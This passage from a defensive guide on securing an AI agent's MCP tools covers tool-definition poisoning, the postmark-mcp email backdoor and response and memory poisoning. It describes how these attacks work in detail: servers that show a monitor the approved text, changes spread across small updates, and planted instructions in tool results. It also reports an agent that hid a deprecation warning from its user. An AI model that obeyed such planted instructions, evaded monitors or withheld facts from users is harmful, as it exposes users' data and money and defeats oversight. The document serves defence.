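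Because of the delay, a careful buyer who connected the server, formatted a paragraph and reread the definitions would have found nothing wrong. A longer trial would have caught this server, but another attacker can set the threshold at 50 calls or at a date in the following month.

### Monitoring by fingerprint

Fogel advises the makers of MCP clients to record a fingerprint of each definition at approval, compare later definitions with it, and require a new approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions. He does not report testing this method. The case for it is mostly logical, since a poisoned definition has to differ from the harmless one it replaces, and even a one-character difference changes the fingerprint. The wholesaler could apply this advice as follows.

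1. **Inventory all tools.** List every server with its address or start command, its version, its tools, and the person who approved each one. The NSA recommends an inventory of this kind, along with regular network scans for servers that nobody has approved.
2. **Put each definition in a standard form.** The same definition can arrive with its fields in another order or with different spacing between them. Sort the fields by name and remove the spacing outside quoted text. Leave the quoted text alone, including any invisible characters.
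3. **Compute the fingerprint.** Include every field, store the result in the inventory, and keep the full text beside it.
4. **Compare at every listing.** Do this whenever the application fetches the list, including during a conversation, and before the model receives it.
5. **Block the tool on a mismatch.** Keep the new definition out of the model's context, and treat any tool missing from the inventory in the same way.
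6. **Show the reviewer the difference.** Display the approved text and the new text side by side, with the changed passages marked and hidden characters visible.
7. **Approve again or reject.** If the reviewer accepts the change, record the new text, its fingerprint, the date and the reviewer's name. Otherwise the block stays.

Refusing calls to a changed tool is not enough at the fifth step. In Invariant's demonstration, the fact tool's poisoned description caused harm through the WhatsApp tool, so an application that loaded the new description and refused only calls to the fact tool would not have stopped the attack.

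Suppose the server behind send_invoice adds a third required field. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the application withholds the tool, and the employee cannot send invoice 1042 until someone reviews the change. The application could avoid this interruption by continuing to give the model the approved definition during the review. That would keep new instructions away from the model, but calls might fail because the server now expects the extra field. The employee would also be using a server whose code may have changed too. For a tool that sends documents to customers, withholding the tool until the review is done is probably better.

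The second step has some practical difficulties. The July 2026 version recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order but does not require it, so the wholesaler should fingerprint each tool separately instead of hashing the whole list. A long list can arrive in several pages, each with its own cache lifetime, and the monitor has to check every page. The new version also lets schemas use more features, including references to text defined elsewhere. If a definition draws part of its text from another document, someone could change that document without altering the fingerprint. The simplest solution would be to refuse any definition that refers to material outside itself.

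Each configuration entry, including its command and arguments, also needs its own fingerprint because of the Cursor flaw, and prompts need them because of Deadbugz. Prompts are harder to monitor, because a legitimate prompt may vary with the values the user supplies. The wholesaler could fingerprint prompts that never vary and switch off the others unless someone needs them.

### How many reviews to expect

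The cost of this routine depends on how often honest developers change their tools. If a firm has N tools and each changes once every T days on average, the number of reviews in a 30-day month is

30 × N / T.

If 60 tools each change once in 90 days, there would be 20 reviews a month. At ten minutes each, they would take about three hours and 20 minutes. The wholesaler, with 20 tools, would have six or seven reviews a month.

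The 90-day interval is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the 60 tools changed every week, there would be about 257 reviews a month, and nobody would read them properly. But changes often arrive together. If the 60 tools came from six servers, and each server released all its changes at once every 90 days, the reviewer would still have 20 differences to read each month, but could read them in two sittings.

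A firm can reduce the number by removing tools it does not use. For packages installed on its own machines, it can also pin the version and update on a schedule, provided someone watches for urgent security fixes in between. It cannot do this for a remote server, because the server's operator decides when it changes.

### Where fingerprints fail

**The tool was poisoned before the baseline was recorded.** This is a particular risk for a firm that starts monitoring after its agents have been running for months. If one of those agents had already called the Deadbugz server three times, the firm would have recorded the poisoned text as the approved version, and every later check would have matched.

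Someone should therefore read each definition before its fingerprint goes into the inventory. It also helps to fetch the list again using a client that the server has never seen. The Deadbugz server kept a separate count for each client, so a new client would have received the harmless definitions, and the difference would have exposed the attack. Under the July 2026 version, tool lists should no longer vary between connections, although they may differ between users with different permissions. If two clients with the same permissions receive different lists at the same moment, the wholesaler should find out why. Matching lists don't rule out poisoning, since a server could send the poisoned text to everyone.

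**A tool's code can change while its definition stays the same.** The backdoor in postmark-mcp arrived in an update, after the package had gained users, as Fogel notes. Such an update need not change the tool's description. A matching definition shows only that the text is the same, but reviewers may easily take a green mark beside the tool to mean that the code is unchanged too. Fingerprints of installed packages can reveal changed files, but the wholesaler cannot fingerprint code on a vendor's machines.

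**The definition changed during a session.** Comparing fingerprints only when the application starts would have caught Invariant's server, which changed between launches, but could have missed Deadbugz, which changed during use. The Deadbugz server advertised support for change notices, so a compatible client could have fetched the new definitions in the middle of a conversation and passed them to the model unchecked.

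A separate monitoring program can also miss changes, because it fetches its own copy of the list, perhaps once an hour, and the server may send the agent a different one. The July version makes this easier for an attacker because it recommends that clients identify themselves in every request. A malicious server could recognise the monitor by name and always send it the approved text. The comparison should therefore run inside the application, or in a gateway that all the agent's traffic passes through, so that it checks the same copy the model will read.

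**The reviewer approves by habit.** The firm with 60 tools faces about 243 reviews a year, or 20 a month. Suppose that, after months of harmless changes, the reviewer reads only one in four carefully. A malicious change then has a 25% chance of being read carefully, however reliable the fingerprints are. An attacker can lower that chance by first sending a series of trivial updates, so that the reviewer expects only trivial changes from that server.

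Sorting changes by risk would help more than urging reviewers to concentrate. A new parameter, a new web or email address, or a mention of another tool could require a second person's approval, while a reviewer could check a corrected spelling in a few seconds. The application can do this initial sorting automatically, but it should not approve a change just because it is small, since replacing a single address can redirect every invoice.

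An attacker could also spread a change over several updates, so that each looks reasonable compared with the one before. For example, they might first add to send_invoice's description that the tool keeps a record of each message, then that the record includes recent correspondence, and finally that the model should supply that correspondence. To catch this, reviewers should compare the new text with the first approved version as well as the latest approved one. This takes longer to read, so it may be sensible to do it only every few updates, or only for tools that handle confidential data.

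### Signed and versioned definitions

A fingerprint mismatch shows that a definition has changed but not who changed it. Digital signatures can help identify who did. The publisher signs the definition with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text. If someone alters the text afterwards, the check fails.

MCP does not do this by default. The NSA notes that the protocol relies on an encrypted connection to protect messages in transit and cannot itself verify that a message is intact. Encryption does not stop a compromised server from sending a poisoned definition. The agency suggests signing the messages, with expiry times and protection against replay, where an attacker resends an old message. The July 2026 change list does not introduce signatures for tool definitions.

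The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which Manish Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2025 as an extension to MCP, combines signatures with fixed versions. A publisher signs each version of a definition and may not alter it afterwards, so any change requires a new version number and a new signature. The client stores the version the user approved and asks for approval again when it receives a different one. Tools must also declare the permissions they need. ETDI can identify the publisher through OAuth, a common standard for granting one program limited access to another.

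For send_invoice, a signature check would stop several attacks that a fingerprint can only flag as an unexplained change. Someone without the signing key could not produce an acceptable new definition, even if they had broken into the vendor's web server, operated a gateway between the vendor and the wholesaler, or offered an impostor tool under the same name. The client could reject the definition without asking a reviewer, who would then have fewer differences to read.

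Old versions of a tool definition still have valid signatures. If version 3 of send_invoice had a description that led the model to make unsafe calls, an attacker could resend it after the vendor issued version 4. A client should therefore refuse to return to an earlier version unless a reviewer agrees. The expiry times that the NSA recommends would also limit how long an old definition stays usable.

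Signatures do not help when the publisher is the attacker. Whoever ran the Deadbugz server could have signed the harmless definitions and the poisoned ones with the same key, and both would have passed verification. ETDI's rules would still have required a new version and a new approval, but that protection comes from comparing the definitions and having someone review the change, as it would with an ordinary fingerprint.

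The same applies if an attacker steals an honest publisher's key or takes over the system that signs its releases. The poisoned definition then arrives with a valid signature from a company the wholesaler has trusted for years, so a reviewer may read it less carefully. The publisher can revoke the key once it discovers the theft, but clients will accept the attacker's definitions until they learn of the revocation. A wholesaler that uses signed definitions should therefore keep its own fingerprints and read the differences even in updates with valid signatures.

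## Checking what the tool's code does

Implementation poisoning means altering a tool's code so that an ordinary call has a hidden effect. For example, a tool can leak every invoice it sends even though its definition is accurate and unchanged since its approval. The altered code runs after the model has decided to call the tool.

Suppose an attacker adds one hidden step to send_invoice. The employee asks the agent to send invoice 1042 to the bakery, and the model makes a correct call. The tool's code adds an outside address as a blind copy, passes the message to the mail service, and returns the usual confirmation. The bakery gets its invoice and sees no other recipient, because email hides blind copies from everyone else on the message. The conversation record shows a correct call and a confirmation that is true but omits the blind copy.

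A model that refused every malicious instruction would still make this call, because its context contains no such instruction. Asking the employee to confirm the call doesn't help either, because the arguments shown are correct. The defender has to examine the tool's code or what it does when it runs.

### The postmark-mcp case

An attack in September 2025 worked this way. Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. One of its employees, Jabal Torres, created an MCP server that lets agents send mail through the service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The genuine server was on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A developer using the name phanpak offered an imitation with the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages, according to The Hacker News (2025).

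Security Boulevard's *Malicious MCP Server Found Quietly Stealing Emails* (2025) reports that the first 15 releases worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, also gives 1.0.16 as the version that turned malicious.

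Postmark-MCP's track record of fifteen releases may have been very short. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. The date is not certain, because ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, was reporting other people's research, but it is still a good reason to check when a package's releases came out as well as how many there are.

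Koi Security found the backdoor when its automated risk engine flagged the package for suspicious behaviour. Its co-founder Idan Dardikman published the finding on 25 September, eight days after the malicious release, in *First Malicious MCP in the Wild* (2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not affect copies already installed.

According to Dardikman's report, which Security Boulevard quotes, the copied mail included password resets, invoices and confidential documents. The copied reset emails are dangerous because whoever receives them may be able to use the links in them. Infosecurity Magazine's claim that the added line lets the server reset passwords seems to be a misreading.

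The only recorded measure of the attack's reach is about 1,500 downloads a week. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* says the server was in "hundreds of developer workflows", but this must be an estimate, because npm counts downloads, not users. One firm's build system may download the same package many times, and automatic mirrors and security scanners fetch new releases that nobody will use. Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 exposed emails is also an estimate based on downloads, and Koi had to assume how many downloads led to active use and how much mail each user sent. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* adds that the true scope is unknown and may have been smaller.

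### Impostor or hijacked account

Published reports disagree about who was responsible. The security firm NopalCyber says in an advisory that someone had compromised phanpak's account, which would make the publisher a victim too. Postmark says it had not published its MCP server on npm, and that a malicious actor created a fake package in its name. So there was no official npm package to hijack, and the publisher was an impostor from the first release.

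Postmark's statement does not rule out that someone else later took over the impostor's account, but other evidence makes this unlikely. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports Koi's finding that the blind copies went to the publisher himself. He could still delete the package when Koi contacted him. Expert Insights notes that he used his real name and had several legitimate projects, which is unusual for a thief, but this is not enough evidence to establish NopalCyber's version.

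The case only partly fits MITRE's older definition of tool poisoning, which concerns the compromise of benign tools already in an agent's environment. Users who updated from version 1.0.15 had a working tool that became harmful. But the same person probably controlled the package throughout and may have planned the change from the start, so "compromise" doesn't quite fit. Users who first installed version 1.0.16 never had a benign tool. MITRE's broader wording of July 2026 covers both groups because it requires only that a tool's effects differ materially from its stated function.

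Other attackers have used the same approach with skills, cloning existing ones and later adding code to steal credentials, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, which reports research by Zenity Labs.

Attackers also break into genuine packages, which fits the older definition better. In September 2026, someone compromised two packages of MemOS, a memory framework for agents, including a plugin for OpenClaw. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reports that both installed programs that stole developers' secrets. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that an attacker published two malicious releases of Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents on 17 November 2026. The toolkit worked as usual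 while the added code looked for credentials. Under MITRE's scheme this may be closer to an ordinary malicious package than a poisoned tool, but the same checks apply.

### Fixing the version

The wholesaler should first pin any package on its own machines to an exact version, so that there is one known set of files to examine. Otherwise the code may change without anyone deciding to update it. A server set to "latest" fetches new package versions every time the agent loads it, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

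Fixing the server to one version is often not enough, because most of the code comes from dependencies, the other packages it needs. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found an MCP server on an administrator's workstation that was fixed to a single release but ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handled encryption. The program that started the server had ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact dependencies and their hashes, and fetched the current versions each time it rebuilt the server's environment.

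Corelight then froze five servers by installing each one once from a lock file, starting it directly and turning off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the team started the servers 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list. The wholesaler can do the same for send_invoice.

Freezing a package also keeps its faults. If the wholesaler had frozen postmark-mcp at version 1.0.16, it would have kept the backdoor. Ordinary security flaws stay too. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the server would otherwise have downloaded that day.

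Some tools are missing from the usual list of software to check. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) explains that a server started through npx, a program that downloads and runs npm packages, appears in no dependency file, so dependency scanners miss it. To security software on the computer, this looks like a trusted program routinely installing a public package. The wholesaler therefore has to compile its list from the agents' configuration.

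The agent's software may also fail to enforce a fixed version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports a way to replace a trusted plugin with a malicious one in four major coding agents, even when the user had fixed the plugin to a particular commit (a recorded state of its code). This is a security vendor's account of its own discovery, but it suggests checking the hashes of the installed files instead of relying on the version setting.

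### Comparing the code

When a new version of send_invoice comes out, a reviewer should compare its files with those of the last approved release before anyone installs it. The reviewer can do this by downloading and unpacking the package without running it. The order matters because the malicious code in the Microsoft case ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommends installing only from an internal store of approved versions, which gives the reviewer a natural point to make the comparison.

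Comparing version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp with the previous release would have shown the one added line. Someone reading the whole program would have had to notice it at line 231. The reviewer should compare every file, including new ones. In the second malicious Microsoft release, the attacker restored the package's original startup code and moved the harmful part into a separate file, so a reviewer who looked only at the main program would have found it unchanged.

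A comparison with the last release has several blind spots:

- The first version of a tool has no earlier release to compare with.
- Dependencies can change while the tool's own files stay the same, so they need the same treatment.
- A large update may bury a harmful line among thousands of honest ones.
- Compiled programs, such as those in the MemOS attack, are very hard to read.
- The code may download more code when it runs.

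Automatic scanners can help when there are many tools to check, but their results vary too much to replace a reviewer. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, cites a study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% of MCP servers as risky and the researchers judged these signals unreliable. His own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. He argues that users can rarely tell from a score whether anyone has read the source code.

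The reviewer next checks whether the package matches its public source. They obtain the source for the same version, build the package from it where necessary, and compare the result with the package from the store. This works even for a first release. The reviewer should find the source through the company's own website, because an impostor can put any link on a package's page. For postmark-mcp, Postmark's website would have led the reviewer to the company's code on GitHub, which lacked the added line. Emailing Postmark would have been quicker, since the company could have said it had no npm package.

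A match shows that the package came from the source, but an attacker who controls the public source can put the backdoor there too. A mismatch can be harmless, because the same source can produce slightly different files on different machines. If the publisher does not explain how to reproduce the package exactly, the reviewer may be unable to tell a build difference from a hidden change.

Waiting before installing an update gives other people time to find problems, and some malicious releases are available for only minutes or hours. But a firm that waited a week before each update would have installed the postmark-mcp backdoor one day before Dardikman's report.

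### Running the tool with canaries

Reading code can miss an effect that is obvious when the code runs, so the wholesaler should run send_invoice on an isolated machine with invented invoices and no real passwords. The machine also needs canaries, which are planted secrets, addresses or servers whose use reveals a leak. In this case, they would be test recipients and fake login keys that raise an alarm if anyone tries them.

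The tester calls the tool directly, without a model, and sends 20 invoices to 20 canary recipients. The mail goes to a test server that records every message and delivers none. If a message has two recipients, the tool has failed. The tester must check the recipient list that the mail server received, because the message that reaches the customer does not show blind copies. If the tool sends mail through an outside service, the tester needs a stand-in for that service or a test account that logs all recipients.

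This test would very probably have caught postmark-mcp on the first message, since the backdoor copied everything. It works less well against code that is active only some of the time. If a hidden effect occurs at random in a share q of calls, the chance of seeing it at least once in n test calls is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1%, a test of 20 calls would have an 18% chance of revealing the effect, and a test of 100 calls would have a 63% chance. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 calls.

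Most attackers would design the code to avoid being caught in a test. It could stay inactive until a certain date, act only on invoices above £10,000, or check for signs of a test machine, such as a missing accounts system or a recently installed operating system. Repeating the same test call would then not reveal it. The tester can move the clock forward, vary the amounts and recipients, and make the machine look used, but cannot try every condition an attacker might choose. A reviewer reading the code therefore has reason to question any check of the date or machine name that has no clear purpose.

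The wholesaler can also continue the test after the tool goes into use. The mail account's log should list one recipient for each call to send_invoice, and a short program could compare the log with the calls every night. If a backdoor waited for real invoices, this check would catch it on the first day it acted, but only after it had sent the first copies.

### Watching traffic and side effects

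During these tests and later in normal use, the wholesaler should compare everything the tool does with what its job requires. To send an invoice, the tool only has to read one PDF from the accounts system and make one request to the mail service, so it has no need to open other files, start other programs or contact any other address.

The malicious Microsoft releases would have failed this comparison in several ways. Their code read the settings of up to 300 other running programs, copied files containing credentials, requested new access tokens from cloud services and sent the results to an outside web address. Paulsen advises blocking all outgoing connections except to addresses on an approved list, which would have stopped the last step unless that address was on the list.

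The same rule would probably have missed postmark-mcp. A blind copy travels through the same mail service as the original message, so the tool needs no connection to the attacker's machine. A network monitor would have recorded ordinary encrypted traffic to Postmark. The added address would have appeared only in the list of recipients, inside the request or in the mail account's log.

Stolen data can also leave through other permitted channels. If the invoice tool is allowed to write to the accounts system, altered code could put confidential text in a field that an outside partner can read. The wholesaler should therefore check the content of important actions as well as their destination, at least for tools that send messages, move money or change records.

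### Code on someone else's machines

If send_invoice runs on the vendor's machines, the wholesaler has no package to pin, compare or check against its source. It sees only the requests it sends and the replies it gets. Even if the vendor publishes the source code, the wholesaler cannot tell whether the server is running that code or will still be running it at the next call.

Outsiders often can't inspect even a remote server's tool definitions. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers from two public directories. Of the 76 he could reach, 63 (82.9%) required a login before showing their tools, six failed to connect properly, and only seven let a scanner read their definitions. The sample is small, the measurements date from June 2025, and most of the servers came from one hosting company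 that requires a login by default. A paying customer could log in and read the definitions, but still couldn't see the code. Sohail suggests a public, signed log of every version of a server's definitions, which would help with altered definitions but not with altered code.

The operator of a remote server can also change. The security company OX Security studied 15,465 MCP servers and found that more than 2% of the host names no longer led to a server, and that anyone could buy some of those names (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*). A buyer could run a new server at an address that agents already trust.

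The wholesaler can still run canary tests on a remote tool and check its effects in systems the wholesaler controls. If the vendor's code sends invoices through the wholesaler's own mail account, that account's log will show a blind copy, but not a copy that the code saves on the vendor's disk. A canary could reveal that theft only if somebody later used the stolen data, for instance by writing to a planted customer address.

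Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, and a customer could compare this with a package built from public source. This would narrow the gap in principle, but the vendor would have to publish the source and a reproducible way to build it. For a tool that handles confidential documents, running the code in-house is simpler if the vendor allows it. Otherwise the wholesaler relies on the vendor's honesty and security, and should take that into account when deciding what data to give the tool.

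### What OX Security's figures cover

OX Security's later report, *Plug and Pray*, tries to measure these problems. Between July and October 2026, the company examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI (the main public store for Python packages), MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controlled, where nobody else could verify the deployed code, and 82% were malicious in their first observed version.

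The magazine does not say which servers these percentages describe, although it does specify that prompt injection and tool poisoning appeared in 22% of *flagged* MCP servers. The 82% almost certainly describes servers that OX considered malicious, because otherwise more than four in five of all the MCP servers it studied would be malicious. The 67% could cover all the servers in the study, which would mean that unverifiable code is normal for MCP, or it could show only where flagged servers run, in which case the figure for ordinary servers is unknown.

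On the most likely reading, OX observed a clean version of about 18% of the malicious servers before they turned harmful. The true share of servers that changed later may be higher, because OX collected its data over about four months and could have missed clean versions from before July. It would also have missed any server whose harmful change nobody has detected yet, and altered code on a remote server is particularly hard to detect.

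The 18% is the share of malicious servers that began clean and changed later, not the chance that a clean server will turn malicious. If 100 of 10,000 servers were malicious, 82 from the start and 18 after a change, then 18 of the 9,918 that began clean would have turned malicious, which is less than 0.2%. The real rate could be very different, because these totals are invented and the article does not give the real ones.

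The percentages also don't measure harm. A server that turns malicious later can already have thousands of users, while one that is malicious from the start may never attract any. The 18% that change later could therefore account for more than 18% of the victims, so the wholesaler should keep checking updates even though most malicious servers are malicious from the start.

The 82% is still a good reason to spend more effort on the first review. These servers have no clean version, so comparing releases or fingerprinting definitions would not expose them. The checks that can still help are confirming who publishes the tool, matching the package to its source and running it with canaries. Confirming the publisher is often difficult, since OX could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

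OX also found that 16% of flagged MCP servers ran code during installation or loading, while 22% had prompt injection or tool poisoning. The 16% figure would not include code that runs only later, such as the postmark-mcp backdoor, which acted when an agent sent an email. The two figures therefore don't show that altered text is more common than altered code.

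## Checking what the tool returns and where its output goes

A tool with a clean, unchanged definition can still return answers that mislead the agent (response poisoning), or send a genuine result to an additional or different destination. Definition fingerprints detect neither problem, and the wholesaler can't inspect code on a vendor's machines, so it has to check the results and their destinations directly.

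### Three changes and where they lead

The first change adds an instruction to the tool's result. Suppose an employee asks the agent to send invoice 1042 to the bakery. The send_invoice tool sends it and returns the usual confirmation, but also claims that delivery is incomplete until the agent supplies the bakery's recent letters. The model may treat this as a normal next step, fetch the letters with the file reader and pass them to send_invoice in a second call. The poisoned tool needs no access to the letters because the agent collects them. MITRE notes that such instructions can also arrive in an image, a link or a field that fits the tool's declared output format.

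A poisoned tool can do harm by returning false data, even if the data contains no instructions. If the customer lookup returns an attacker's address as the bakery's, the model passes it to send_invoice, and even an unaltered send_invoice delivers the invoice to the attacker. False payment details can do more harm. Suppose the wholesaler adds an invoice lookup, a tool that finds a supplier's bill and returns the amount, the due date and the account number to pay. If the account number is false, the agent prepares a payment to the attacker and the bank carries it out. A model that resisted every injected instruction would make the same mistake, because nothing in the result shows that the number is false.

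An altered tool can redirect its output without changing the content. Suppose another tool exports each day's invoices to a folder that the wholesaler's accountant uses. If an altered version wrote the file to an outsider's folder instead, the accountant's books would lack a day's invoices and somebody would probably complain. If it wrote the file to both folders, every system that depends on the export would work as usual. The blind copies in the postmark-mcp case went to an extra destination of this kind.

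The changes can also overlap. If a tool returns a false upload address and the agent sends the file there, the tool has both returned false data and redirected the agent's output.

### Why each change can go unnoticed

A poisoned invoice lookup can return the right supplier, amount and due date but the wrong account number. An employee who checks the amount against the supplier's paper invoice will find that it matches, and may then trust the rest of the record more. The tool can also return correct results most of the time, so that it seems reliable in a short trial.

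Checking the format won't reveal false output either. A false account number has the usual number of digits, and an invented error message looks like any other error. Programs that read the result accept it because every field is in the right place.

The employee usually sees only the agent's summary, which may omit important information even when there is no attack. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at the security company Glow, described to Help Net Security a session in which an agent looked up a software package and received a notice that it was deprecated, meaning its developers advised against using it. The agent installed the package anyway and never told the user. An agent could just as easily omit a suspicious line in a tool's result from its summary.

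An investigator needs the raw result as the model received it, because opening the original document may not show everything the model read. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a case in Microsoft's service for managing software projects. The description of a proposed code change could contain a comment that the web page did not display, while Microsoft's official MCP server passed the full text to the agent. The server did not alter the text, so this was not response poisoning, but a person comparing the agent's behaviour with the web page would not have seen the comment.

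### How one result outlasts its session

A poisoned result normally leaves the context when the conversation ends, but it lasts longer if the agent saves part of it. The agent might store the false account number in its memory as the supplier's usual account, or copy it into a supplier list that other employees and agents share. A week later, another agent could pay from that list without calling the invoice lookup. Replacing the lookup would not correct the saved copies, which need to be cleaned separately.

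*MemHarmBench* (2026) gives a similar example of this risk. An imported note tells an agent to use a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent keeps this as a default rule. When the user asks for a routine summary in a later session, the agent completes it but names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The wrong name is easy to miss because the user still gets the summary they asked for.

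Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systematization of Knowledge* that shared files can carry harmful content between tools, sessions and agents. Information about where the content came from can be lost on the way. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), independent security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated attacks in which one agent passes an injected instruction to the next as an ordinary work task. The second agent trusts the first and may carry out a command it would have refused from an outsider.

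Code running on the user's machine can change an agent's memory without going through the model. *Bad Memory* (2026), which studies the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, cites an exploit in which a malicious npm package changed an agent's memory files. A defender who finds a false entry in memory therefore cannot assume that the agent wrote it.

### A test across two sessions

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often stored material affects later work in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* They call the attack cross-session stored prompt injection, by analogy with a web attack in which harmful content stays on a site until a visitor loads the page. They built an agent resembling OpenClaw, with a memory, a folder of working files and 14 tools. Their 486 test cases, set in online retail, travel and finance, were each designed to plant a false fact, bias a preference or change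 an action.

Every run had two sessions. In the first, the agent received the attacker's request and could save something from it. The researchers then ended the session and discarded the conversation, but kept the memory and files. In the second session, the agent received a harmless request from a user. The researchers tested five models and repeated each case three times.

An attack had to pass three stages. The agents stored the material in 77.4% of attempts on average. In 86.3% of those cases, the material entered the context of the second session, and in 64.6% of the cases where it did, it had the effect the attacker wanted. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded. (Multiplying the three averages gives 43%, because the rates vary between models.)

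Attempts to plant false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 35.5% for attempts to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for attempts to bias its preferences. Xie and colleagues argue that a model readily accepts a new fact from stored text as background, but a planted preference has to compete with the criteria the agent already uses. A supplier's account number is a fact, so the wholesaler is exposed to the kind of attack that succeeded most often.

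The weak stage differed between models. In the retail cases, GLM-5.1 stored the material in 37.0% of attempts but acted on it every time it came back from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B stored it in 96.3% of attempts but acted on it only 39.6% of the times it came back. If other routes into memory stayed open, a firm using GLM-5.1 would gain little from only getting the model to store the material less often, because the model acted on whatever material came back.

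Storage location also mattered. Material in files that the application loads at the start of each session always entered the context, while material that the agent had to search for entered it about half the time. Most failures occurred because the agent never searched. A file of standing rules should therefore have the strictest write controls.

The researchers also tried scanning incoming text with four open-source filters designed to detect prompt injection or unsafe content. The filters caught between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks in the first session, and between 0.4% and 36.2% in the second.

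The 41.9% success rate is for attacks that arrived as a request to the agent instead of a tool result. Agents may store the two at different rates, so the figure is not a success rate for poisoned tools. The results for the later stages probably apply better to poisoned tools, because by then the material is already in storage. About 54% of the stored material went on to work (41.9% divided by 77.4%). The tested models include Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, but attacks succeeded most often against the much newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro in all three settings (53.1% to 73.6%), so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

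### Checking results before the agent acts on them

No single check covers all three changes. The table sets out what each can do for the wholesaler.

| Check | Instruction in a result | False data | Redirected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the structure | Removes text that the expected format has no room for | Catches only impossible values | No help |
| Compare with a second source | No help | Catches a wrong value if the source is independent | No help |
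| Label text by origin | May make the model less likely to obey | No help | No help |
| Require approval for actions that a result prompts | Stops the action if the employee refuses it | Helps only if the employee checks the value | Helps only if the agent does the sending |
| Reconcile destinations | Shows afterwards where data went | Reveals an unknown recipient or payee | Catches it if independent records cover the channel |

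MITRE recommends validating tool inputs and outputs outside the agent, which makes sense because a model that has already been misled can't be relied on to check the text that misled it. For send_invoice, the application could check the structure of the output, accepting only an invoice number, a time and one of a few permitted status codes, and discarding everything else. The request for the bakery's correspondence would then never reach the model. Error messages need the same check, or the attacker will put the request there instead.

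Checking the output's format works badly for the file reader, which returns free text. It also accepts any false value in the right format. Many bank account numbers contain check digits that catch typing errors, but an attacker's real account number has valid check digits too.

**Important values should be checked against a second source.** The wholesaler can keep its own list of supplier accounts, taken from signed contracts, and check every account number against it before paying. The list has to be independent of the invoice lookup. If both draw on a database that the attacker has altered, both will show the same false number. When a number differs, someone should phone the supplier, using the telephone number in the contract and not one from the lookup. Suppliers do change banks, so some of these calls will be unnecessary.

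A program can compare every number with a list at little cost. If the only second source is a paper file or a phone call, the wholesaler may have to settle for a sample. Suppose the agent makes 500 invoice lookups a day and 2% of them, or 10, return a false account number. If a reviewer checks 50 at random, the probability of finding at least one false number is

1 − C(490, 50) / C(500, 50) ≈ 0.65,

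where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k lookups from n. The reviewer would miss the problem on about 35% of days. Checking 50 lookups on each of two such days would raise the chance of finding it to 88%, and reaching 95% in one day would take about 130 checks.

The calculation assumes that every lookup is equally likely to enter the sample, that the reviewer checks no lookup twice, and that the reviewer recognises every false number. Checking only the first 50 lookups each morning would break the first assumption, and could miss a tool that returns false numbers only in the afternoon. The reviewer should also check the results the agent received, because repeating a lookup might return the correct number.

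Sampling is much weaker against a careful attacker. If the tool falsifies one large invoice a day, a random check of 50 of the day's 500 lookups has only a 10% chance of including it. It would be better to check every large payment and every account number that differs from the one last used, and to sample the rest. These checks should happen before the payments go out, because finding a false number afterwards does not recover money already sent.

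An application can label tool results as outside material so that the model treats them as data. Microsoft uses a form of this called spotlighting, which wraps untrusted text in markers. The Azure DevOps server marked wiki pages and build logs this way, but the security company Manifold found that its tool for proposed code changes returned unmarked text. In Manifold's demonstration, a hidden comment led the agent to read a confidential page in another project and post it where the attacker could see it. Labelling has to cover every tool, so the application should add the labels itself instead of relying on each server to do it.

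Labeling all tool output still offers limited protection. Google's Chrome team says that models process instructions and data as "a single sequence of tokens" and so cannot guarantee safety by themselves, in guidance quoted by Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*. In tests by Tenet Security, coding agents ran planted commands from an error-tracking tool even after being told to ignore untrusted data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. A label also doesn't stop an agent from using a false account number, since the agent is supposed to use the data.

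**Preventing results from triggering actions.** MITRE advises restricting tool calls once untrusted data enters the context, and always considering user confirmation for actions with serious consequences. Restricting calls after every result would block legitimate work, because the agent needs the address from the customer lookup to send the bakery its invoice.

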